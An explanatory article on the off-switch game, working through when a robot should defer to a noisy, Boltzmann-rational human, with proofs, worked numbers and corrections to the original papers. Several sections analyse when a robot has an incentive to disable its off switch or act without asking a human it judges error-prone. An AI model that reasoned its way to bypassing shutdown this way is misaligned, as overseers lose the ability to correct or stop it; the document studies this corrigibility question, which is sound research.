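# When a Robot Should Defer to a Noisy Human: Deference Thresholds in the Off-Switch Game

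## The off-switch game and the robot's incentive to defer

The off-switch game is a small mathematical model of a machine that can stop a person from turning it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *The Off-Switch Game* to find out when such a machine would have a reason to leave the switch alone. The model is a common starting point in research on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people oversee it, correct it and shut it down. Its two players, a human H and a robot R, play one round over a single proposed action.

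The off-switch game addresses the worry that a machine that maximises a fixed objective will have a reason to disable its off switch, even if it has no survival instinct. Almost whatever the objective is, the machine can usually achieve more of it while running. As Stuart Russell, one of the game's four inventors, put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues tried to remove the reason to disable the switch by adjusting the machine's utility function, the numerical scale on which it ranks outcomes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues read this approach as yielding at best a robot that is indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. In their own game, the robot's objective is H's utility, but the robot is unsure what that utility is.

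### Players, options and payoffs

Suppose R is a booking assistant and the action is a reservation at an expensive hotel. Write U for the utility of that action to H, measured against R doing nothing. U is positive if the booking would leave her better off and negative if it would leave her worse off. R moves first and has three options:

- It can act, which means carrying out the action without giving H a say. Disabling the off switch is one way to do this.
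- It can defer, which means telling H what it would like to do and waiting. H then either allows the action or switches R off.
- It can choose self-shutdown.

| R's choice | H would switch R off | H would allow the action |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Defer | 0 | U |
| Self-shutdown | 0 | 0 |

H's choice only matters in the middle row. The zero for a switched-off robot is a convention that fixes where the scale starts.

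H knows U and R does not. R has a belief about U instead, a probability distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. One might ask why H does not simply tell R the number. The model assumes that she can't: people are bad at writing down their own utility functions, and in the restatement by Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, H knows the utility of the action but cannot describe it directly to R. All that passes from her to R is a yes or a no. (The assumption that H knows everything relevant is a strong one. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops it, and there a robot sometimes avoids shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational.)

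R also models H's choices with a function π(U), the probability that she allows an action whose utility to her is U. As Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) point out in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, this makes the "game" closer to a decision problem, because only R optimises anything and H is represented by a set of probabilities.

Each cell of the table has one number because both players receive the same payoff, which is H's utility. R places no separate value on staying switched on, so the model excludes, by assumption, a robot with aims of its own. In this game, R bypasses H only because it expects her to choose badly. The remaining question is whether R does better, as measured by H's utility, by asking her or by going with its best guess.

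### Measuring the incentive

The incentive to defer, Δ, is the expected value of deferring minus the expected value of R's best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(μ, 0)

The symbol E stands for an average over R's belief about U. Inside the brackets, an action worth U goes ahead with probability π(U) and otherwise yields nothing, so π(U)U is what deferring pays on average for that value of U. Acting has expected value μ and self-shutdown has value 0, and R would pick the larger, hence max(μ, 0). R defers when Δ is positive. (A reader who goes to the original will find Δ described there as the difference between the action and the next best option. The formula makes it clear that the option meant is deferring.)

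It helps to compare deferring with each alternative separately. R's gain over acting is E[π(U)U] − μ, which equals E[−U(1 − π(U))]. This gain comes entirely from the cases in which H presses the switch, since in all the others R does the same thing either way. A press is worth −U: it saves something if the action was harmful and throws something away if the action was good. R's gain over self-shutdown is E[Uπ(U)], and it comes entirely from the cases in which H lets the action through. Deferring has to beat both alternatives, so Δ is the smaller of the two gains:

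Δ = min{ E[−U(1 − π(U))], E[Uπ(U)] }

### Why a rational human always makes deferring safe

If H is perfectly rational, she allows the action when U is at least 0 and switches R off when U is negative. The gain from deferring rather than acting is then the average harm she averts by switching R off, and the gain from deferring rather than self-shutdown is the average benefit of the actions she allows. Neither gain can be negative, so Δ cannot be negative either.

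This is the first half of Theorem 1 in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The second half is that Δ is strictly positive if R gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. Both conditions are needed, because deferring only ties with acting if R is sure that the action does no harm, and only ties with self-shutdown if R is sure that it does no good. Agrawal and colleagues state only that harm must be possible. That is enough for the bell-shaped beliefs they later use, since a bell curve always puts some weight on both sides of zero, but not for every belief.

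The argument holds whatever the shape of R's belief, and R need not be especially doubtful. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells Russell's hotel example with numbers. R thinks that U is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking outright is worth 10 on average. If R asks, there is a 60% chance that H approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18 and Δ is 8. If the range is instead −10 to 90, R is 90% sure that H wants the hotel. Booking is then worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so R should still ask, but Δ has shrunk to 0.5. A confident robot still has an incentive to defer to a rational human, but that incentive may be very small, which will matter a good deal once the human starts making mistakes.

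### The running example

The calculations from here on use a standard case in which R's belief about U is Gaussian with mean μ = 1 and standard deviation σ = 1. R thinks the action is probably good, and its expected value is equal to the standard deviation of R's estimate.

For a Gaussian belief and a rational H, the incentive to defer has a closed form:

Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ)

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) at the point x, and Φ(x) is the share of the area under that curve lying to the left of x. When μ is positive, the whole expression is the average harm that H averts by pressing the switch. In the running example φ(1) is 0.242 and Φ(−1) is 0.159, so

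Δ = 0.242 − 0.159 = 0.083

Acting is worth 1 and deferring is worth 1.083. R assigns a 15.9% probability to the action being harmful, with an average loss of 0.525 if it is. Deferring to a rational H avoids that loss, which adds 0.159 × 0.525 ≈ 0.083 to the expected value.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot how the incentive to defer, Δ, varies with R's belief. It grows with σ and shrinks as μ moves away from zero in either direction. At μ = 1, Δ is 0.083 when σ = 1, 0.396 when σ = 2 and 0.004 when σ = 0.5. Changing the sign of μ does not change Δ, so it is still 0.083 at μ = −1 and σ = 1. But R now compares deferring with shutting itself down, and H helps by occasionally allowing a good action that R would have abandoned.

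### Asking as free information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the reasoning as exactly analogous to the theorem in decision theory that the expected value of information is never negative. I. J. Good proved a version of it in 1967. The theorem applies to someone who maximises expected utility, can learn something before choosing without giving anything up, and is certain to update her beliefs by conditionalization, which means moving to the probabilities given what she has learned. On average, she does at least as well by learning first as by choosing at once. The new information either leaves her choice unchanged, so she loses nothing, or changes it to one that now looks better.

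In the game, R learns the sign of U from H's answer. The sign is enough, because R only has to decide whether the action should happen. A robot that knew the exact value of U would do no better than one that defers to a rational H. So the 0.083 in the running example is also the most that any information about U could be worth to R.

Deferring differs, however, from learning in Good's theorem, where the person who learns keeps the decision. Someone who commissions a survey can ignore it if they find it unconvincing, but once R defers, H's answer settles the matter. If R could hear her answer and then make up its own mind, Good's theorem would keep the value of asking at zero or above however erratic she was, since R could ignore a worthless answer. Because her answer binds R, Δ can fall below zero. Neth makes the related point that once signals can mislead, an agent can value information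 without valuing deference.

Neth also doubts that AI systems will meet the assumptions of Good's theorem. An agent that gives extra weight to worst cases may refuse free information because it fears misleading evidence, and so may an agent that is not certain to update correctly. Asking may also not be free, if the proposal itself changes what H wants. These are fair doubts about treating deference as a kind of learning, but they have less force against Theorem 1, which needs weaker assumptions. With a rational H, deferring yields U when U is positive and 0 when U is negative, which is always at least as much as acting or self-shutdown would yield. Even a robot that cared only about the worst case would therefore lose nothing by deferring, and R has no updating to do, since H makes the decision. The objection about changing H's preferences still applies to Theorem 1, because the game assumes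 that U stays fixed while R asks.

### A switch pressed by lightning

R's incentive to defer comes from the link between H's choice and U. Suppose instead that something other than H, such as a lightning strike, might switch R off while it waits, and that R stays on with a fixed probability p regardless of U. Waiting is then worth pμ. R does at least as well by acting at once if μ is positive, which is worth μ, or by switching itself off if μ is negative, which is worth 0. At best, waiting breaks even, for example when μ is zero. In the running example, a 5% chance of a strike makes waiting worth 0.95, against 1 for acting at once.

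A robot that models its human, H, as a random hazard is at best indifferent to deferring to her, and would otherwise try to act before she could press the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see the same structure in earlier work by Soares and colleagues, where the robot is also indifferent at best. Waiting for H's decision is useful only to the extent that she is more likely to press the switch when the action is bad for her.

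### A robot with no doubt

Cutting the link is one way to destroy the incentive. The other is to remove R's uncertainty. Suppose R puts all its probability on a single value of U. Then π(U) is a single number as well, and H's answer can't tell R anything that it doesn't already believe. From where R stands she might as well be lightning. The incentive to defer becomes

- Δ = −U(1 − π(U)) if U is positive
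- Δ = Uπ(U) if U is negative

Neither line can be greater than zero. If R is certain that U = 1 and H allows the action 95% of the time, Δ is −0.05, the same loss as from the 5% lightning strike. If R is certain that U = −1 and H wrongly allows the action 5% of the time, Δ is again −0.05. When R is certain of U, any chance of human error makes deferring strictly worse than R's best alternative. This is Corollary 1 of the original paper: if R is certain of U, deferring is optimal if and only if H is rational. Even with a rational H, deferring only ties with R's best alternative.

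The two cases of this formula (the paper's Equation 4) are swapped in both the 2016 preprint and the conference version, *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), which attach −U(1 − π) to negative U and Uπ to positive U. As printed, the formula would make Δ zero or more for every human, which contradicts the corollary it is meant to prove. The corollary itself is correct. The preprint also calls a rational H necessary for Δ to be greater than zero, where the conference version correctly has "greater than or equal to". Wängberg and colleagues repeat the strict inequality in their summary.

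Certainty about U requires knowing the facts of the case as well as H's tastes. R could know exactly what H likes in a hotel and still be unsure about U, because H has heard about the building site next door and R has not. Artificial agents are usually designed to take their reward function as given, which amounts to being certain about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that such an agent has an incentive to disable its off switch unless the human is perfectly rational.

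Real humans make mistakes, but their decisions still depend on U. For any H who makes mistakes, Δ equals its value with a rational H minus the expected utility lost to those mistakes. In the running example, the robot therefore still gains by deferring if the expected loss is below 0.083. The size of the loss depends on which mistakes she makes. The usual assumption is that she is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that she errs more often when little is at stake.

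## What it means for a human to be Boltzmann-rational

A Boltzmann-rational H allows an action worth U with probability

π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β))

Here β, the choice noise, is a positive number that sets how random H's choices are. Suppose that β is 1 and R proposes a hotel booking. H allows it 73% of the time if it is worth +1 to her and 98% of the time if it is worth +4. She errs equally often on harmful bookings, allowing one 27% of the time if it is worth −1 and 2% of the time if it is worth −4. At U = 0 she is as likely to press the switch as not, but both choices are then worth the same to her.

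The name comes from statistical physics, where a formula of the same form gives the probability that a system is in a state with a given energy, with temperature in place of β. Other authors call the rule "softmax" or "logit", and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call an H who follows it "noisily rational".

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds that H allows the action are exp(U/β) to 1, so every additional β of utility multiplies them by about 2.7. They are 2.7 to 1 when U equals β and 55 to 1 when U is four times β. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the probability of a wrong decision as proportional to the exponential of the loss. With a minus sign in front of the loss, that is exactly true of the odds of a wrong decision. It is nearly true of the probability once the stake is several times β.)

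As β approaches 0, the S-shaped curve steepens into a step and H becomes the rational human of Theorem 1. As β goes to infinity, the curve flattens until she allows half of all actions, whatever they are worth. She is then equivalent to the lightning strike of the previous section, with p equal to one half. Since her choices are at worst random, no value of β describes someone who tends to pick the worse option.

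### The units of β, and a warning about notation

β is in units of utility, because U/β has to be a pure number. A β of 1 therefore tells R nothing until R compares it with the stakes. If typical actions are worth hundreds either way, an H with β = 1 almost never errs. If they are worth hundredths, she is close to flipping a coin. Someone who switches from measuring utility in dollars to measuring it in cents has to multiply β by 100 along with everything else.

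Much of the literature uses β for the inverse quantity. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) multiplies utility by β, whereas the off-switch papers divide by it. Its β is 0 for a human who chooses at random and infinite for a perfectly rational one, so a choice noise of 0.5 corresponds to a β of 2. Agrawal and colleagues keep the original off-switch convention, in which β is 0 for a perfectly rational human. The quickest way to tell which convention a paper follows is to check its β for perfect rationality.

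### Where the rule comes from

The formula is older than the off-switch game and has two separate roots in psychology. In *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, Yellott (1977) worked out in detail how the two are related.

R. Duncan Luce's choice axiom, proposed in 1959, requires the odds between any two options to stay the same whatever other options are available. If the axiom holds, each option can be assigned a positive number v so that a person picks it with probability equal to its share of the total v. H then allows the action with probability v(action)/(v(action) + v(off)). This becomes the Boltzmann rule if v is exp(U/β), but that exponential link between v and utility is a further assumption, which the axiom doesn't imply.

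L. L. Thurstone's 1927 model describes what happens in the chooser's mind. Each option produces an impression of its value, random noise blurs that impression, and the person picks whichever option looks better at that moment. Economists call such models random-utility models. In the off-switch game, H perceives the action as worth U + e₁ and switching off as worth 0 + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are independent noises, and she allows the action if U + e₁ is larger.

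The shape of her choice curve depends on the distribution of the noise. Thurstone assumed a normal distribution. The logistic curve comes out if each noise instead has a double exponential distribution, which means that it falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x/β)). The derivation is short:

1. Fix the first noise at e₁ = x. H allows the action if e₂ is below U + x, which has probability exp(−exp(−(U + x)/β)).
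2. Write t for exp(−x/β). The probability in step 1 becomes exp(−t·exp(−U/β)), and t itself has density exp(−t) on the positive numbers.
3. Average over t. The integral of exp(−t(1 + exp(−U/β))) from 0 to infinity is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), which is the Boltzmann rule.

The derivation also makes β easier to interpret, because the difference between the two noises has a standard deviation of about 1.8β. In the running example, if H has β = 1, the noise in its comparison between the action and switching off has a standard deviation of about 1.8, which is larger than R's own uncertainty about U (σ = 1).

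Nothing in the off-switch game requires double exponential noise. Yellott proved that it is the only noise that reproduces Luce's axiom when people choose among three options as well as two, but that other distributions also reproduce it for pairs, and H only chooses between two options. Normal noise gives almost the same curve for pairs. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) use normal noise for the human in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, with the same reasoning that she chooses almost at random between options she can barely tell apart and almost deterministically when the gap is wide.

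The two curves diverge at high stakes. At a stake of 4, a normal curve matched to β = 1 (a blur of 1.7) gives an error rate of 0.9%, against 1.8% for the logistic. At a stake of 10, the error rates are about 1 in 500 million for the normal curve and about 1 in 22,000 for the logistic. A modeller who sees only close decisions could not tell which curve is right, and would have to guess how fast errors disappear at high stakes.

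### Other ways of choosing badly

Human error can take other forms, and R has to treat them differently. The table gives the probability that H allows an action under four models of her.

| Model of H | U = −4 | U = −1 | U = +1 | U = +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 1 | 2% | 27% | 73% | 98% |
| Fixed error rate of 10% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
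| Bias: undervalues every action by 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A fixed error rate suits slips, such as hitting the wrong button. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) considers both Boltzmann-rational humans and humans with a fixed error rate, whom it calls ε-greedy. In the usual definition, an ε-greedy person picks at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the best option. A random pick between two options is wrong half the time, so ε = 0.2 gives the 10% error rate in the table. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) replaces the logistic curve with a fixed probability that the human is rational. Wängberg and colleagues use a similar model in which an irrational human minimises her own utility, which Benavoli and colleagues find counterintuitive. If an irrational H always picks the worse option, her error rate is the probability that she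 is irrational.

At a stake of 1, the Boltzmann-rational H in the table loses 0.27 per decision on average, and the H with a fixed error rate loses 0.1. At a stake of 4, the losses are 0.07 and 0.4. With a fixed error rate, the expected loss grows in proportion to the stake, but a Boltzmann-rational H errs so much less often as the stake rises that her expected loss eventually shrinks towards zero.

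Bias, unlike noise, does not average out. The biased H in the table rejects an action worth +1 every time R proposes it, so asking her again won't help. She also errs in only one direction, blocking good actions but never allowing bad ones. A Boltzmann-rational H blocks an action worth +U exactly as often as she allows one worth −U. Agrawal and colleagues show that whenever H has this symmetry, flipping the sign of R's belief leaves Δ unchanged. The symmetry found earlier for a rational H therefore still holds when she is noisy, but not when she is biased.

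### Do people err less when more is at stake?

The Boltzmann rule makes the empirical claim that a person's error rate falls toward zero as the stake grows. This is hard to test because an experimenter needs to know U to measure the stake, and often the only evidence of what something is worth to a person is what she chooses. If the experimenter infers that A is worth much more to her than B because she nearly always picks A, those same choices can't also show that she errs less when the stake is large.

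Experiments that ask people to compare options in pairs can partly avoid this problem by using three options. Suppose that someone prefers A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time. Under Luce's axiom the odds multiply, so she should prefer A to C 88% of the time. Thurstone's normal noise predicts 89%. A fixed error rate predicts 73% again, because a wider gap would not make her more reliable. None of these predictions requires the experimenter to know U.

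The data Yellott reports favour a curve that rises with the gap. Thurstone found that normal noise agreed very closely with his experimental results. Dawkins published a large set of pair comparisons in 1969 that fitted his own threshold model very well, and that model would predict 86% in the example above. But these experiments measure how consistent people are, not how often they are right. Someone who consistently undervalues A will look perfectly reliable, because the estimated value of A includes her bias.

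Evidence also comes from people's real-life choices. The economist Daniel McFadden developed the logit model into a practical forecasting tool and set out the method in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). His team then used it to predict how many people would ride BART, a new rail system in the San Francisco area. They surveyed travellers in 1972 and 1973 and interviewed the 1973 sample again in 1975, when the trains were running. McFadden reports in Access Magazine that the model forecast that BART would carry 6.3% of work trips, while the official forecast was about 15% and the actual share was 6.2%.

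The forecast was strikingly accurate, though McFadden himself says it was partly right for the wrong reasons. His team overestimated both how far people would walk to public transport and how many would keep taking the bus. The result also supports the off-switch game's model of the human only indirectly. It shows that logit probabilities can add up to the right total across a population, but not whether individual commuters chose better when they had more to lose.

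A direct test would need a task with known right answers, in which the experimenter varied how much a mistake matters separately from how hard the judgement is. Pair comparisons and travel surveys do not separate the two, and the Boltzmann rule can't either, because it uses the size of U to represent both.

### When the stake is high and the judgement is hard

Suppose R proposes an update to the software that controls a power grid. The update is worth +100 if it is sound and −100 if it contains a hidden flaw, and the operator has a few minutes to decide. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, her chance of a mistake is about 1 in 10⁴³. But she may be close to guessing, because the two cases look the same to her and the difference in their value doesn't help her tell them apart.

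Shutdown decisions may often be like this. McFadden writes in Access Magazine that people's perceptions are especially likely to mislead them when the options are unfamiliar, when the choice calls for statistical thinking, and when some features of an option are out of sight. The operator faces all three conditions. Benavoli and colleagues add that a person under time pressure may choose at random. The operator also lacks information that would settle the question, which is the situation *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* starts from.

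People may take more care over important decisions. The operator could run tests, call a colleague or ask for another day. McFadden similarly defends simple choice models by arguing that people learn not to trust their first impressions and adopt protective habits, such as adding up the distances on a map instead of judging them by eye. This seems right for commuting, which people do every day, but it is less reassuring for a decision that an operator may face only once, about a system she did not build.

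One can keep the formula and let β vary with the decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in effect do this in their example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. A fault in the car could matter enormously, but the toddler would struggle to understand the problem, so they give the toddler a high β and conclude that the car should not offer an off switch. The high β reflects this decision as much as the child, who may be perfectly reliable when choosing the nicer of two snacks.

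If β can vary, however, higher stakes don't necessarily make errors rarer. If β is always half the stake, the error rate is 12% whether the stake is 1 or 100, and the Boltzmann rule reduces to a fixed error rate. Errors vanish at high stakes only if β grows more slowly than the stake, which probably holds for hotel bookings but may well not hold for the power grid.

### β as the robot's confidence in its model

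So far β has described H, but Fisac and colleagues use it to measure how well R's model of H fits her behaviour. Their robot is a small quadcopter that shares a room with a walking person and predicts her path by assuming she will take the most direct route to a known goal. In one scenario she swerves to avoid a coffee spill that is missing from the robot's model. The swerve is sensible, but it is irrational under the model. The robot responds by lowering its confidence in the model, which in the notation used here means raising β. It then predicts a wider range of places she might go and plans its flight around them.

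Economics has a similar idea. In *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, McFadden assumes that a household always picks the home with the highest utility. The random term in the model stands for features of the homes that matter to the household but that the researcher has not observed. The household makes no mistakes, and its choices look noisy only because the researcher's data are incomplete.

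Whether H presses the switch by mistake or for reasons R has missed matters a great deal when R is deciding whether to defer. Suppose R calculates that a certain kind of booking is worth 1 to H, but she presses the switch on 27% of such bookings, as the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 predicts. If her presses are mistakes, each one loses her a benefit of 1, so asking her lowers her average payoff by 0.27. Suppose instead that she never errs and that R's figure omits something she cares about, which averages zero and varies just enough to produce the same 27%. Then she presses only when the booking would have made her worse off, and asking her raises her average payoff by 0.31.

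A high β is therefore a reason for R to bypass H if it measures her mistakes, but a reason to consult her if it measures gaps in R's model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues interpret β as measuring H's mistakes, so they count any choice that goes against the sign of U as a mistake.

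## Why deferring loses value as the human's choices get noisier

Acting is worth μ and self-shutdown is worth 0 however H behaves, so β affects only the value of deferring, which falls as β rises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot this decline for Gaussian beliefs with three different means. The definitions of Δ and the Boltzmann rule directly imply that the value also falls for any other belief, unless R is certain that U is exactly 0.

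### The proof

If a booking is worth +1 to H, she allows it 88% of the time when β is 0.5 and 73% of the time when β is 1, so the value of asking her drops from 0.88 to 0.73. If the booking is worth −1, the chance that she wrongly allows it rises from 12% to 27%, so the value of asking her drops from −0.12 to −0.27. The value falls by 0.15 in both cases. A higher β moves π(U) towards one half, so H allows fewer good actions and more bad ones. The payoff π(U)U therefore falls for every U except 0, so its average over R's belief falls too.

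We can use calculus to find how fast the value of deferring falls as the human's choices get noisier. Here s(x) is the logistic curve 1/(1 + exp(−x)) and s′ is its slope, so π(U) = s(U/β).

1. For a given U, asking H is worth U·s(U/β) on average. The only β in this expression is inside the curve.
2. As β changes, U/β changes at the rate −U/β². By the chain rule, the payoff changes at the rate U · s′(U/β) · (−U/β²), which is −U²s′(U/β)/β².
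3. Averaging over R's belief gives the rate for Δ, because the other part of Δ, max(μ, 0), does not contain β:

dΔ/dβ = −E[U²s′(U/β)]/β²

4. U² is never negative and the logistic curve always slopes upwards. The right-hand side is therefore negative, unless R is certain that U is exactly 0.

Step 3 assumes that the derivative of an average equals the average of the derivatives, which is valid here because U²s′(U/β)/β² depends only on the ratio U/β and never exceeds 0.44. Δ therefore falls by at most 0.44 per unit increase in β, whatever R believes. Extra noise reduces Δ most for actions with stakes of about 2.4 times β. It has little effect when the stakes are near zero, because H's mistakes then lose little value, or when they are many times β, because she still gets those actions right.

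The proof holds R's belief about U fixed while β varies, which is appropriate if β measures H's mistakes. But if R raises β because it has found that its model of H is incomplete, it should usually also become less certain of U, in which case Δ does not necessarily fall.

### From a perfect judge to a coin flip

At β = 0, H is a perfect judge and Δ takes its value from Theorem 1. As β grows, she approaches a coin flip and the value of deferring approaches μ/2, so

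Δ → μ/2 − max(μ, 0) = −|μ|/2

If H decides by coin flip and R defers to her, R loses half the benefit it expected from acting when μ is positive. When μ is negative, R faces half the expected harm of acting, which it could have avoided by switching itself off.

Suppose that μ is not zero and that R gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. Then, as H's choice noise β rises, Δ falls continuously from above zero to below zero, so it crosses zero exactly once, at the noise threshold β*. R defers if β is below β*. Otherwise, it acts if μ is positive and shuts itself down if μ is negative.

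Both conditions matter. If R is sure of the sign of U, Δ is already zero at β = 0, and any noise makes it negative. The earlier result about a robot with no doubt therefore extends to a robot that knows only the sign of U. A robot that is sure a booking is worth between 2 and 10 gains nothing from asking, and it loses something if H is at all noisy.

If μ is zero but R is uncertain about U, Δ stays positive at every finite β. Acting and self-shutdown then have equal expected value, so R loses nothing by letting H decide, and even a noisy H is more likely than not to choose correctly. With σ = 1, Δ falls from 0.399 for a rational H to 0.025 for an H with β = 10, but deferring is still R's best option.

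### The running example

In the running example R's best alternative to deferring is to act, so Δ is the harm that H's presses avert minus the benefit that they throw away. The figures below come from averaging numerically over R's belief. (Rounding leaves two of the rows off by 0.001.)

| β | Harm averted | Benefit thrown away | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0 | 0.083 |
| 0.25 | 0.077 | 0.017 | 0.059 |
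| 0.5 | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.184 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.051 | 0.323 | −0.272 |
| ∞ | 0.042 | 0.542 | −0.5 |

Deferring breaks even at β = 0.5, in agreement with a formula that Agrawal and colleagues prove for Gaussian beliefs. Most of the loss from noise comes from blocked good actions (third column). R assigns an 84% probability to the action being good, and H blocks more of these good actions as her choices get noisier. The harm averted can fall only by half, from 0.083 to 0.042, because even an H who chose at random would stop half of all harmful actions. At β = 1, the value H loses by blocking good actions is about three times the harm she averts.

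A little noise reduces the value of deferring only slightly. Raising β from 0 to 0.25 lowers the value by 0.024, and raising it from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers the value by another 0.059. When β is small, the total loss is roughly 1.64 × β² × d, where d is the height of R's belief curve at U = 0, so doubling β roughly quadruples the loss. The β is squared because noise both widens the range of U in which H is likely to err and increases the typical loss from an error in that range.

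At high noise the curve flattens again. At β = 10, Δ is −0.45, slightly above its limit of −0.5, because H's choices still depend slightly on U at any finite β.

If μ were −1 instead of 1, the last column would be the same, by the symmetry described earlier. But above β = 0.5, R would switch itself off instead of asking H, because she might let a harmful action through. So a noisy enough H leads an optimistic robot to act without asking her and a pessimistic one to shut down, and only the optimistic robot overrides her control.

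### Why H's error rate is not enough

It would be convenient to sum up H by how often she errs. Wängberg and colleagues propose a formula of this kind for the value of deferring, and they intend it for any belief and any pattern of errors. It takes the total benefit R expects from good actions and multiplies it by the probability that H is right when U is positive. It then adds the total harm R expects from bad actions, as a negative number, multiplied by the probability that she is wrong when U is negative. (Their theorem as printed has the probability that she is right in this second place, but the proof and their own explanation make it clear that the probability of an error is meant.)

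In the running example with β = 1, H allows 75.7% of good actions and 37.9% of harmful ones. Good actions contribute 1.083 to R's expected value from acting and harmful ones contribute −0.083. The formula therefore gives

0.757 × 1.083 − 0.379 × 0.083 ≈ 0.788

The true value of deferring is 0.875, and Δ is −0.125. The formula gives a Δ of −0.21 because it assumes that each mistake loses the average stake, while a Boltzmann-rational H makes most of her mistakes on actions that matter less. The formula is exact if her error rate depends only on the sign of U, as it does for a human with a fixed error rate. It does not cover errors that depend on the size of U, for which R needs to know which actions H gets wrong as well as how many.

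### Splitting Δ into random overruling and good judgement

Theorem 2 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gives a split of Δ that does take the size of U into account. It uses the event C, in which H "corrects" R by overruling its best guess. If μ is positive, R's best guess is to act and C occurs when H presses the switch. If μ is negative, R's best guess is self-shutdown and C occurs when H allows the action. The probability of C is therefore

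- Pr(C) = E[1 − π(U)] if μ is at least 0
- Pr(C) = E[π(U)] if μ is negative

Despite the name, C includes the occasions on which H is wrong to overrule R.

The split is easiest to derive from a general fact about averages. The average of a product equals the product of the two averages plus the covariance, which measures how far the two quantities rise and fall together. Applied to the value of deferring, this gives

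E[π(U)U] = μE[π(U)] + Cov(U, π(U))

To get Δ, subtract the value of R's best alternative. If μ is at least 0, that value is μ, and μE[π(U)] − μ is −μE[1 − π(U)]. If μ is negative, the best alternative is worth 0 and the term stays as μE[π(U)]. Both results equal −|μ|Pr(C), so

Δ = Cov(U, π(U)) − |μ|Pr(C)

So far nothing depends on the shape of R's belief. If the belief is Gaussian, the covariance can take another form, σ²E[π′], where π′ is the slope of H's choice curve: how much more likely she is to allow an action if it is worth slightly more to her. The result is Theorem 2:

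Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

The substitution rests on Stein's lemma, which the statistician Charles Stein published in 1981. For a Gaussian quantity X with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a smooth function g that does not grow too fast, the lemma states that

E[(X − μ)g(X)] = σ²E[g′(X)]

The left-hand side is the covariance of X and g(X). If f(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, its slope f′(x) is −(x − μ)f(x)/σ², so we can replace (x − μ)f(x) with −σ²f′(x) in the integral for the left-hand side. Integration by parts then moves the derivative from f to g and removes the minus sign, which gives the right-hand side. The boundary term is zero because f approaches 0 far from the mean and g, which is π in the off-switch game, stays between 0 and 1.

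The first step depends on a lemma that holds only for the normal distribution, as Brown, DasGupta and colleagues (2002) note in *The Heat Equation and Stein's Identity*. For other beliefs, the covariance form of the split still holds, but one can't in general replace the covariance with σ²E[π′].

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach Theorem 2 by a slightly different route, through the formula for Δ as the smaller of two gains. With Stein's lemma it becomes

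Δ = min{ −μE[1 − π(U)], μE[π(U)] } + σ²E[π′]

The proof sketch appears to swap the two cases. In it, the minimum is the first term when μ is negative and the second when μ is zero or positive. But when μ is positive, the first term is negative and the second is positive, so the minimum is the first. When μ is negative, the minimum is the second. Following the sketch literally in the running example with β = 1 gives 0.875 instead of −0.125. The 0.875 is R's gain over shutting itself down, which is the wrong comparison for a robot that would otherwise act. The error is in both the preprint and the conference version, but the theorem is correct.

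### What the two terms measure

The term |μ|Pr(C) is what R would lose on average if it were overruled at random as often as H overrules it. In the running example with β = 1, H presses the switch 30.3% of the time. The action is worth 1 on average, so R would lose 0.303 if the presses were random. But H is more likely to press when the action is bad, and the term σ²E[π′] measures the resulting gain, which is 0.178. Subtracting the loss from the gain gives −0.125, as in the table.

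With a rational H, the credit for good judgement is 0.242 and the loss from random overruling is 0.159, the same numbers as in the earlier closed formula for her Δ. (These are limits as β goes to 0, because a rational H's choice curve jumps at U = 0 and has no slope there.) At β = 0.5 both terms are 0.225 and cancel. At β = 2 the credit has shrunk to 0.112 and the loss has grown to 0.384.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also conclude from the theorem that R strictly prefers deferring if and only if E[π′] is greater than |μ|Pr(C)/σ², and that deferring is never optimal if E[π′] is negative. A negative E[π′] means that H is, on average, more likely to allow an action the worse it is for her. For a Boltzmann-rational H, E[π′] is always positive because her choice curve slopes upwards at every β. It can still be too small for R to prefer deferring, as it is in the running example once β exceeds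 0.5.

For a Boltzmann-rational H, the average slope has a simple form:

E[π′] = E[π(1 − π)]/β

This follows because the slope of the logistic curve at any point is its height times one minus its height. The 1/β comes from the chain rule, since π(U) is s(U/β). The product π(1 − π) is the variance of a yes-or-no choice that is "yes" with probability π. It is greatest, at one quarter, when H is equally likely to say yes or no, and close to zero when her answer is almost certain.

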